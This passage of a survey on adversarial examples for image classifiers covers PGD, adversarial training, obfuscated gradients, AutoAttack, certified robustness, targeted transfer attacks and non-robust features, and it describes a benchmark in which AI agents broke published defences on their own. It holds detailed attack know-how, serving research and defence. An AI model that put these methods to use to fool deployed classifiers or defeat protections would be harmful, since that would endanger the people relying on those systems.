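The real boundary is curved, so the first move may not reach it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the attack usually needed fewer than three rounds. After the last round, they enlarged the total perturbation by 2% to push the picture across the boundary.

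On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's average perturbation had an L2 norm of 0.19% of the picture's own norm. The fast gradient sign method needed 4.7% to fool the network on 90% of pictures. Part of this difference comes from the choice of norm, because the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount and is not designed to keep the L2 norm small. The L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues produced perturbations closer in size to DeepFool's, but on a digit classifier it took more than four seconds per picture, compared with about a tenth of a second for DeepFool.

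DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest perturbation. It follows the boundary that looks nearest from each point, and another boundary may bend closer.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

An attacker with a fixed budget can improve on the fast gradient sign method by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Dong (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, writes the step as:

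xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

J is the loss for the true label y, and α is the step size. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the clip operation returns it to the edge of the allowed range. Dong used 20 steps of 0.15ε for white-box attacks. The steps add up to 3ε, which leaves room to change direction.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started this search from a random point within the budget and called it projected gradient descent, or PGD. They also used it to train networks. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after the worst allowed change to each picture:

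minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The trainer takes a batch of pictures, runs PGD on each to approximate the maximum loss, updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, and repeats. With ten attack steps, each update takes roughly eleven times as many gradient computations as an update in ordinary training.

Madry and colleagues compared three ways of training a wide network on CIFAR-10 and tested each with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of test pictures each network classified correctly.

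| Training | Clean pictures | Fast gradient sign method | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| On examples from the fast gradient sign method | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| On examples from PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The network trained on one-step examples did better on one-step attacks than on clean pictures, but PGD fooled it every time. It had learned to make a single gradient step harmless without becoming robust to other changes of the same size. Training on PGD examples did make the network more robust, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about eight points. Madry and colleagues also ran PGD from many random starting points and found that the final losses were similar, which suggested that other gradient attacks would not do much better. That prediction has held up fairly well, since later attacks reduced the robust accuracy of their published model only to about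 44%.

Adversarial training has since become the main defence, but it is still awkward to use. One-step training takes much less compute, but after working for a while it can suddenly lose its robustness to PGD, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest fast method collapsed in about half its runs. With an added safeguard, none of the four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed, and robust accuracy was 50.45% on a small network. A multi-step method still did better, but took several times as much compute.

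With multi-step training, robustness declines more gradually. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a network's robust accuracy on test pictures jumps when the trainer first reduces the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then falls as training continues. Trainers therefore often save the network after each pass through the data and keep the version that was most accurate under attack on a separate set of pictures.

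Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the nonlinear function in each unit of a network curves. Robust accuracy was highest when the function's largest second derivative was between about 4 and 10, across two network designs and three methods of adversarial training. They trained each setting only once, so small differences between settings could be due to chance.

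### Defences that hid the gradient

Many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation than adversarial training, and many of their results overstated how well the defences worked. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

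A defence can hide the gradient in several ways. It may include an operation that rounds numbers, such as JPEG compression, so that a tiny change to the input usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. It may transform each picture at random, so that a gradient calculated for one random draw is wrong for the next. Or it may run a long chain of computations in which the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large.

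Athalye and colleagues found a way around each obstacle. For a rounding operation, the attacker runs the real defence to get the output, but replaces the operation with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. JPEG compression returns a picture much like the original, so the attacker can calculate the gradient as if compression left the picture unchanged. For a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. For a long chain of computations, the attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of other variables whose gradients behave well. One defence transformed ImageNet photographs with methods that included JPEG compression, and its accuracy under attack fell to zero.

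Gradients can also vanish for a numerical reason. Multiplying every weight and bias in the 100-pixel classifier by 100 raises the logits of the first picture from (3, 1.5, 0) to (300, 150, 0). Every decision boundary stays where it was, so the classifier is no more robust. But the probability of B is now about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The confidence becomes exactly 1 and the gradient of the usual loss exactly zero, so the fast gradient sign method leaves the picture unchanged. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem by using a loss based on logits, and broke an early defence called defensive distillation.

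Three checks can help detect hidden gradients. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and a white-box attack at least as well as a black-box one. An attack that can change the picture without limit should always succeed, because it could replace the picture altogether. If the results for a defence fail one of these checks, the attack is probably flawed.

Weak attacks still make some defences look more robust than they are. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests simple defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. Agents protected by JPEG compression had an accuracy of 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence. Accuracy fell to 8.3% when the attacker knew about the compression and used a smooth approximation for the gradient. With random noise as the defence, accuracy was 39.6% against the first attacker and 12.1%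 against one who averaged over noise draws. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports a similar drop for diffusion purification, which uses a generative model to clean each picture before classification. The method's apparent robustness collapsed after Kassis and colleagues calculated its gradients correctly and sampled its randomness properly.

### AutoAttack, Square Attack and RobustBench

These failures showed that researchers needed a standard test that did not depend on how well authors attacked their own defences. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail.

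Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with large steps, halve the step when progress stalls, and continue from the best point so far. One uses the usual loss. The other avoids the numerical problem with large logits by using a ratio of gaps, which in its simplest form is:

(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For the first picture this is 1.5/3 = 0.5, and it stays 0.5 when all the logits are 100 times larger, so the attacker still has a useful gradient. The third attack, FAB, looks for a minimum-norm perturbation. Like DeepFool, it approximates the boundaries as flat, but it also keeps pulling the search back towards the original picture.

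Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), uses only the model's scores and no gradient, so hiding the gradient does not help the defender. It begins by adding vertical stripes of +ε and −ε to the picture. It then picks a square at a random position, sets the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε in each colour channel, and queries the model. It keeps the change only if the true class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. In AutoAttack, the search uses up to 5,000 queries per picture.

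Two of AutoAttack's four parts are targeted attacks that aim at several wrong classes in turn, although any error counts as a success. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a target in such a test only guides the search. Another attack, BETA, also tries the wrong classes one by one and keeps the best result, and it matches AutoAttack in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. An attack that seeks any error can therefore work better by trying specific wrong classes, because a single search may follow the most promising direction at the start and get stuck.

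Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which covers face classifiers trained to protect the privacy of their training data, shows the benefit of combining attacks. At a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, one classifier's accuracy fell from 95.0% on clean images to 88.8% under Square Attack, 16.9% under FAB, 0.9% under each of the two versions of PGD, and zero under all four attacks together. Square Attack alone would have made this classifier look very robust. On other models the gradient attacks fail, and a large further drop under Square Attack is then a sign of hidden gradients.

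Croce and colleagues also launched RobustBench in 2020, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It restricts which models may enter, to keep out defences that make gradient attacks fail without making the model more robust. A fixed test can still become less reliable if researchers design defences around it, so RobustBench accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence and aims to list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

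### What an attack can measure and what a certificate can prove

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because an attack can miss the smallest perturbation that causes an error and find a larger one, or none.

The three pictures in the 100-pixel example show how loose the bound can be. At a budget of 0.04 per pixel, the true robust accuracy is zero, because some wrong label is within reach for every picture. An attacker who only adds multiples of t, the direction towards C, needs 0.06, 0.035 and 0.045 on the three pictures, so they succeed only on the second and report a robust accuracy of two thirds.

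Scionis and colleagues looked for combinations of minimum-norm attacks that would tighten the bound, using 17 models to choose the attacks and 13 others to test them. Over the whole range of L∞ budgets, their largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 test models. AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7%, and the new combination between 99.1% and 99.9%, where 100% means matching the best perturbation that any attack in their pool found for each picture. AutoAttack is therefore close to the best known attacks on these models, though an unknown attack could be stronger.

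They also question ranking models at a single budget. When they varied the budget, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the L∞ ranking. Under the L2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places.

To get a lower bound, the defender needs a proof that no perturbation within the budget can work. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies all the copies, and outputs the most common label. If the underlying classifier gives that label to a share p of noisy copies, with p above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below R can change the output, where

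R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so noise of σ = 0.25 gives a radius of 0.32.

The formula comes from the worst case. Adding δ to the picture shifts every noisy copy by a distance ‖δ‖₂. The share of copies with the original label falls most when that label's region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The share then drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which reaches one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ = R.

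The defender has to estimate p from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and a cautious estimate, which left a 0.1% chance of an invalid certificate. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of pictures against all perturbations with an L2 norm below 0.5, and accuracy on clean pictures was 67%.

This guarantee covers every possible attack within the radius, including future ones, but the radius is small compared with the changes the leaderboard allows. A typical ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, and changing all of them by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of about 6.1. A radius of 0.5 allows a change of only about 0.0013 to every value, which is a third of one brightness step.

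Other methods prove robustness by calculating bounds on a network's outputs over all allowed inputs, without adding noise. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that a model's accuracy under AutoAttack is always at least as high as its certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

### Robust accuracy in 2026 and its cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 RobustBench models with ordinary classifiers that had no adversarial training. The table gives percentages for the two main L∞ rankings.

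| | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust model: clean accuracy | 93.6 | 78.80 |
| Most robust model: robust accuracy | 75.28 | 62.12 |
| All listed models: mean clean accuracy | 87.49 | 73.12 |
| All listed models: mean robust accuracy | 53.44 | 46.69 |
| Best ordinary model: clean accuracy | 99.50 | 91.00 |

In both rankings the most robust model uses MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues published in 2024. The method removes small variations in the internal features of a network that has already had adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the classifier gets 6.4% of pictures wrong before any attack, and AutoAttack causes errors on another 18.3%, which leaves a robust accuracy of 75.3%. A 2019 model listed by RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 59.53%, so the record rose by about 16 points in five years.

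When Bunzel studied the leaderboard, its newest model also dated from 2024, and the ranking does not include every result. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a very large network on a huge collection of web images and reported about 71% on ImageNet at the same budget.

Bunzel focuses mainly on how much accuracy robust models lose on clean pictures. The most robust model scores 5.9 points below the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points below it on ImageNet. These gaps combine the effect of adversarial training with differences in network design. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the matches across all the rankings used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With only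 exact matches, the CIFAR-10 loss was similar, at 7.9 points.

Robust models lose much more clean accuracy when there are more classes to confuse. On CIFAR-100, which has small pictures like CIFAR-10's but 100 classes, the most robust model has 75.13% clean accuracy and 44.78% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the best ordinary model has 96.08% clean accuracy.

### AI agents that attack published defences

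Breaking a defence usually takes an expert, who reads the code, finds out why ordinary attacks fail and designs one that works. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this alone. It collected 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simpler ones written as exercises for students. An agent receives the code and 1,000 pictures, and must return the pictures altered by no more than the allowed amount. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

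Their agent worked in four stages. With the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 published defences running in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22, and succeeded with a one-step attack on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. The agent often failed on operations with no simple gradient. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, it never fixed the problem. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

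The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025) reports higher rates, with its agents together breaking 37% of the published defences and 87% of the exercises. The newer model Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Agents could therefore already break some published defences unaided in mid-2025. AI models have become much better at coding since then, so these rates probably understate what agents can do in late 2026.

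A successful attack on this benchmark does not always refute the paper that proposed the defence, because the collected code sometimes simplifies the defence or uses poor settings. By the time of the study, human researchers had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences were ineffective.

### Whether small budgets are the right test

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that few real attackers need changes too small to see. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. The people who wore masks to fool ID.me's identity checks did not limit themselves to small pixel changes either. On this view, a decade of work has improved robust accuracy, but robust accuracy matters little for security.

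The best reply, given in the 2019 guidelines *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, is that a small budget is precise enough to test against, and that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under looser limits too. A clear rule also prevents arguments about whether the attacker cheated. This allowed Athalye and colleagues to prove that published defences did not work, which would have been much harder if each defence had used its own idea of a realistic attack.

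A model that withstands some attacks may still fail against others. Talluri cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each model, the models did worse than random guessing.

The assumption that small changes leave a picture's content intact also sometimes fails at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people some of the altered pictures that had fooled a leading robust model. They estimated that human accuracy under such attacks would level off near 90%, because some altered pictures no longer clearly showed the original object. A perfect score at this budget may therefore be neither possible nor desirable.

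*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether four robust ImageNet classifiers had learned to sort pictures as people do, which would also help against larger changes. The researchers used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, such as one labelled a lion by one classifier and a race car by the other. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

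On pictures designed to make a classifier disagree with one of the others, that classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed. Reznik and colleagues also ran simulations to check that their method did not force this result. In the simulations, a classifier that matched human judgement agreed with people about 86% to 88% of the time, even on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier.

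Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to create the pictures, give a fairer measure of everyday agreement. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, higher robust accuracy was not associated with closer agreement. The pictures lay far outside the small budgets used in training, so the models had not failed at what they were trained to do. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep the same label near each training picture, but gives no direct guidance about where one category should end and another begin farther away.

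## Forcing a chosen label, 2016 to 2026

Some attackers need the model to output a particular wrong label. Someone trying to fool a face-recognition lock, for example, gains nothing unless it mistakes them for an authorized person. An attacker with white-box access can nearly always make an ordinary network output the chosen label. A perturbation computed on a surrogate often makes the victim model give a wrong label, but for years it almost never produced the chosen one.

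### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner started from the same problem as Szegedy and colleagues, which was to find the smallest perturbation that gives a picture x the label c. They also replaced the condition on the label with a loss, but they built theirs from logits instead of probabilities:

f(x′) = max(highest logit of any class other than c − z_c(x′), −κ)

The loss is positive while another class leads and reaches zero when c draws level. The number κ sets how far ahead c must get before the loss stops falling. The attack then solves

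minimise ‖δ‖₂² + a · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The constant a sets the trade-off between keeping the perturbation small and making the attack succeed. Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w, so that every pixel stays between 0 and 1 whatever value w takes.

Suppose the attacker wants the first picture in the 100-pixel classifier, with logits (3, 1.5, 0), to be labeled C, and sets κ to zero. If a is below 0.18, the penalty on size keeps the best perturbation from reaching C. At 0.18, the best perturbation brings all three logits to 2.25. Its L2 norm is 0.47, about three times the 0.15 needed to reach B. The loss compares C with the highest other class, so the attack does not stop at the nearer boundary between A and C, where B would lead. Raising κ to 1 increases the norm to 0.67 and C's probability from one third to 0.58.

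Raising *a* above 0.18 makes no difference in a linear classifier, but it makes the result worse in a deep network, because the first steps follow the direction that lowers *f* fastest, almost regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest *a* that works. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded when *a* was below 0.1. It always succeeded when *a* was above 1, but with larger perturbations.

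"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compared seven losses on images of digits. With a random wrong label as the target, the perturbation's average L2 norm was 3.47 for the logit difference and 4.35 for cross-entropy, the usual loss −log p. A loss based on the difference between two probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. As a picture moves towards the target, the target's logit rises almost linearly, whereas its probability barely changes at first and then changes very quickly. For one of the probability-based losses, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original picture and about one half near the adversarial example. Any loss weight *a* large enough to start the search was therefore far too large by the end.

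### Easy and hard targets

The attack produced the chosen label for every picture on all three datasets. The table gives the average size of the perturbation for the easiest wrong label, a random one and the hardest one. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner tried 100 wrong labels for each picture instead of all 999.

| Dataset and measure | Easiest label | Random label | Hardest label |
|---|---|---|---|
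| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet, pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

Under the L2 norm, forcing the hardest label requires a perturbation about twice as large as forcing the easiest on MNIST, three times as large on CIFAR-10 and seven times as large on ImageNet. This ratio varies even more with the norm. On ImageNet it is 2.5 under L∞ but more than 100 when the attacker minimises the number of changed pixels. Even the hardest ImageNet labels require only a small perturbation. An L2 norm of 2.22, spread evenly over the roughly 268,000 values in one of these pictures, is about one brightness step per value.

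A one-step attack rarely finds these perturbations. On the same ImageNet network, the fast gradient sign method could always cause some error, but it reached a random target for only 2% of pictures and the hardest target for none, however large the step. Liu, Chen and colleagues offer an explanation in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). They altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, one a gradient direction and the other random, and mapped the labels that five networks gave to points on the resulting plane. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels anywhere on the plane. A one-step attack can only move a picture along one line, and most labels never appear on that line.

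The 100% success rate comes from minimum-norm attacks on networks without adversarial training. Defensive distillation, which had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, did not lower it. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average L2 norm of the perturbation needed to reach a random label from 0.33 to 0.60. Limiting the perturbation to a fixed size and using adversarial training make much more difference. Any targeted attack that succeeds also counts as a successful untargeted attack, so on the CIFAR-10 model with 75.3% robust accuracy at 8/255, a targeted attack can succeed on at most about a quarter of pictures, unless it finds errors that AutoAttack misses.

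### Chosen labels that did not transfer

Liu and colleagues were the first to measure how often a chosen label transfers between large networks. They used 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly, and for each one they picked by hand a target label far in meaning from the true label. They computed perturbations on one network and tested them on the other four.

Untargeted perturbations caused errors on 61% to 95% of the pictures, depending on the pair of networks. Targeted perturbations always produced the chosen label on the network used to compute them, but on other networks they did so for only 0% to 4% of the pictures. The perturbations were already large, typically changing each value by about 23 brightness steps, and making them larger did not help.

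Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that perturbations transfer because different networks learn similar weights. But Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of these ImageNet networks were almost at right angles. The boundaries around the correct label still lined up well, so a picture that crossed the boundary on one network often crossed it on another. The networks agreed less on which labels lay farther out.

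Liu and colleagues then attacked four networks at once by maximising the average probability that the four assigned to the target label, and tested the resulting pictures on a fifth. The fifth network now gave the target label for 46%, 43% and 38% of pictures for the three ResNets, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. When the fifth network was a ResNet, two of the four attacked networks shared its design. The typical change also grew to about 30 brightness steps. Untargeted perturbations made from four networks fooled the fifth at least 94% of the time, with changes of only about 17 steps.

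A competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference tested both goals on a much larger scale. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, run on 5,000 new pictures with L∞ budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. The attackers could not query the defences. One team won both attack tracks, scoring 0.78 for causing any error and 0.40 for causing the chosen one.

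The score of 0.40 probably overstates how well chosen labels transferred. The winning team had seen no targeted transfer in its own tests, so it computed its perturbations directly on several widely used public networks. It presumably scored best where defenders had built on the same networks. Each targeted attack in the competition failed to produce the chosen label even once against at least one defence.

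Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, reported the contrast between untargeted and targeted attacks most clearly. Huang's untargeted attack, computed on seven networks with a budget of 16/255, fooled many other public networks about 90% of the time or more, and two adversarially trained networks about 60% of the time. Huang concluded that the targeted version "does not transfer well and is not robust". The untargeted method randomly rotated and rescaled the picture during the search. Huang left this step out of the targeted attack because it made that attack fail much more often, even on the networks used to compute it.

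### Vanishing gradients and longer attacks

*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) argues that researchers had given up on simple targeted attacks too early. Most had stopped after 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for an untargeted attack, but targeted attacks keep improving for much longer. Zhao and colleagues also found that randomly resizing and padding the picture at each step greatly improved targeted transfer, because it keeps the perturbation from depending on details of the surrogate. Huang had found that random changes hurt, but the competition allowed only about five seconds per picture, which may have been too short for the search to converge.

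The second problem was the loss. A targeted attack with cross-entropy minimises −log p_c, where p_c is the surrogate's probability for the target. The derivative with respect to the target's logit, z_c, is p_c − 1. With two classes and a target logit 6 higher than the other, p_c is 0.9975 and the derivative is only −0.0025. Further steps then barely reduce the loss, although the perturbation may still be too weak to make another network predict the target. Zhao and colleagues used the simplest alternative, the loss −z_c, whose derivative with respect to z_c is always −1.

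A small gradient cannot be the whole explanation, however. These attacks use only the sign of the gradient, so the steps stay the same size unless the gradient rounds to zero. The direction also matters. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the picture is

Σₖ pₖ (∇zₖ − ∇z_c), over all classes k other than c

Each competing class is weighted by its probability on the surrogate. Much of each step therefore lowers the surrogate's strongest competitors, which may not be the victim's strongest. The loss −z_c has no term for competing classes, so minimizing it only raises the target's logit.

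Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, tracked the logits during attacks on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target's lead grew quickly in the first few steps and then levelled off, after which the highest logits all fell together. They kept the lead growing by dividing every logit by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 5, a lead that would normally level off at 10 can reach 50. With a very large T, the method is almost the same as minimising −z_c.

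The best T depends on the surrogate, so they also tried dividing the logits by the current gap between the two largest. The target's lead is then always 1, which keeps its probability below 0.73 however large the gap was before division. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (Weng, Luo and Li, 2024) later added the spread of all the logits to the calculation, because the best adjustment still varied between surrogates.

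### Which surrogates work on which victims

The table gives targeted success rates, in percent, from the 2023 study after 300 steps. The budget was 16/255, four times that of RobustBench's main ImageNet ranking. All attacks included random resizing and padding. The last column shows the method that divides by the gap between the top two logits.

| Surrogate | Victim | Cross-entropy | −z_c | Divided by gap |
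|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 42.7 | 71.8 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 29.1 | 62.4 | 65.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 4.6 | 10.9 | 12.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 18.4 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 10.9 | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | 2.8 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 0.6 | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 0.3 | 13.9 | 14.5 |
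| VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

The choice of loss matters more when the attack runs for more steps. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, cross-entropy reached a 27.0% success rate after 20 steps and −z_c reached 31.4%, a difference of only 4.4 points. After 300 steps the difference was 29 points.

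The choice of surrogate matters at least as much. ResNet-50 is a good surrogate for two of the three victims, but perturbations computed on Inception-v3 almost never produce the chosen label on other models, whichever loss the attacker uses. Transfer between two models also depends on which one is the surrogate. Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 produce the chosen label on VGG-16 65.7% of the time, but those computed on VGG-16 do so on ResNet-50 only 12.0% of the time.

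More varied inputs help the weak surrogates. One method projects the picture onto three-dimensional objects, such as a pillow or a book, at each step of the search. Combined with division by the gap, it succeeded an average of 57.2% of the time across nine victims with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 41.7% with VGG-16 and 16.3% with Inception-v3. Two of the victims were adversarially trained, and on these no combination that Weng and colleagues tested exceeded 1.7%. Huang's untargeted perturbations had fooled similar networks about 60% of the time, but Huang's surrogates included adversarially trained networks.

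Some targets transfer better than others. Weng and colleagues ranked the classes for each picture and attacked DenseNet-121 using examples made on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy loss, success fell from 77.4% when the target was the second-ranked class to 7.0% when it was the last of 1,000. With the loss −z_c, it fell from 83.7% to 52.4%. Testing only highly ranked targets therefore makes targeted attacks look easier and hides much of the difference between losses.

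An attacker can do better by training a separate network to generate perturbations for one target label. Weng and colleagues did this for ten labels, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and T = 5. The perturbations made four other networks output the chosen label 87% to 93% of the time. Training a generator takes far more computation than attacking one picture. None of the four victims was an Inception network, the hardest kind to attack in the table.

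More recent tests include vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches and differ more from the usual surrogates. *Everywhere Attack*, published in January 2025, aims at the target in separate blocks of the picture as well as in the whole picture. It reports that perturbations from ResNet-50 that minimise −z_c gave the chosen label on the transformer ViT-B/16 for 2.7% of pictures, and that attacking the blocks as well raised this to 9.2%. On Visformer, which combines a transformer with convolutional layers, the rate rose from 16.0% to 32.2%. Success rates on commercial services depend on how researchers count success. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports an average of up to 70% on Google Cloud Vision, but counts any appearance of the target in the returned list of labels.

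### A turtle classified as a rifle

A perturbation in the physical world has to survive changes in angle, distance and light that the attacker does not control. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) rendered the object at each optimisation step under random viewpoints, lighting conditions and camera noise, then changed its surface pattern to raise the target label's average log-probability across the renderings. A penalty kept the rendered object looking close to the original. Random resizing against an unknown victim model works similarly, because there too the perturbation has to succeed under many variations the attacker cannot predict.

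"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a printed model turtle with a pattern computed to make the Inception-v3 classifier output "rifle". In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier output "rifle" 82 times, another wrong label 16 times and "turtle" twice. It also labeled a printed baseball "espresso", as intended, in 59 of 100 photographs. These results show that an attack can force a chosen label from many viewpoints, but the attackers had white-box access to the classifier, and the experiment does not show whether the same objects would force that label on another network.

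### Non-robust features

A faint pattern can make a network mistake a turtle for a rifle, though the two have nothing obvious in common. The linear account by Goodfellow and colleagues explains how tiny changes to an input can add up in favour of any class, but it does not explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people ignore.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the patterns are useful. In their account, pictures contain robust features, such as the shape of an ear, which still indicate the class after a small perturbation. They also contain non-robust features, which help predict the class on ordinary pictures but can be reversed by a small perturbation. A network learns both kinds because training rewards accuracy.

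They tested this by training a network on pictures that looked mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class and compute a small perturbation that makes the network output it.
3. Relabel the perturbed picture with the target. A picture that people see as a dog may now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled pictures only.
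5. Test the new network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

With targets chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. This suggests that the perturbations were not meaningless quirks of the first network, since the new one learned something useful about real pictures from them.

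With random targets, the new network might still learn from robust features, because a perturbation could add a trace of the target's, such as a faint outline of a cat. That trace would help predict the label, while the visible content of the pictures no longer does. In a second version, Ilyas and colleagues always moved the label to the next class in a fixed order, so every dog, for example, received the same wrong label. The visible content now consistently matched the wrong class, so a network that relied on it would get nearly every test picture wrong. The new network still classified 43.7% correctly, so much of what it learned came from the perturbations.

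This gives a reason for transfer, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same non-robust features. It is compatible with the finding by Liu and colleagues that chosen labels almost never transferred, because the new network learned from 50,000 perturbations, and a signal too weak to change another network's label on one picture can still be clear across thousands. Later transfer results fit this explanation. Zhao and colleagues observed that perturbations from long attacks on the target's logit visibly reflect the target class, and the labels of these perturbations transfer best.

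The experiment shows that adversarial perturbations computed by a standard method contain enough useful features to train a network, though that network does much worse than one trained on the original data. This doesn't establish that all adversarial perturbations consist of useful features.

### How much of the space a class takes up

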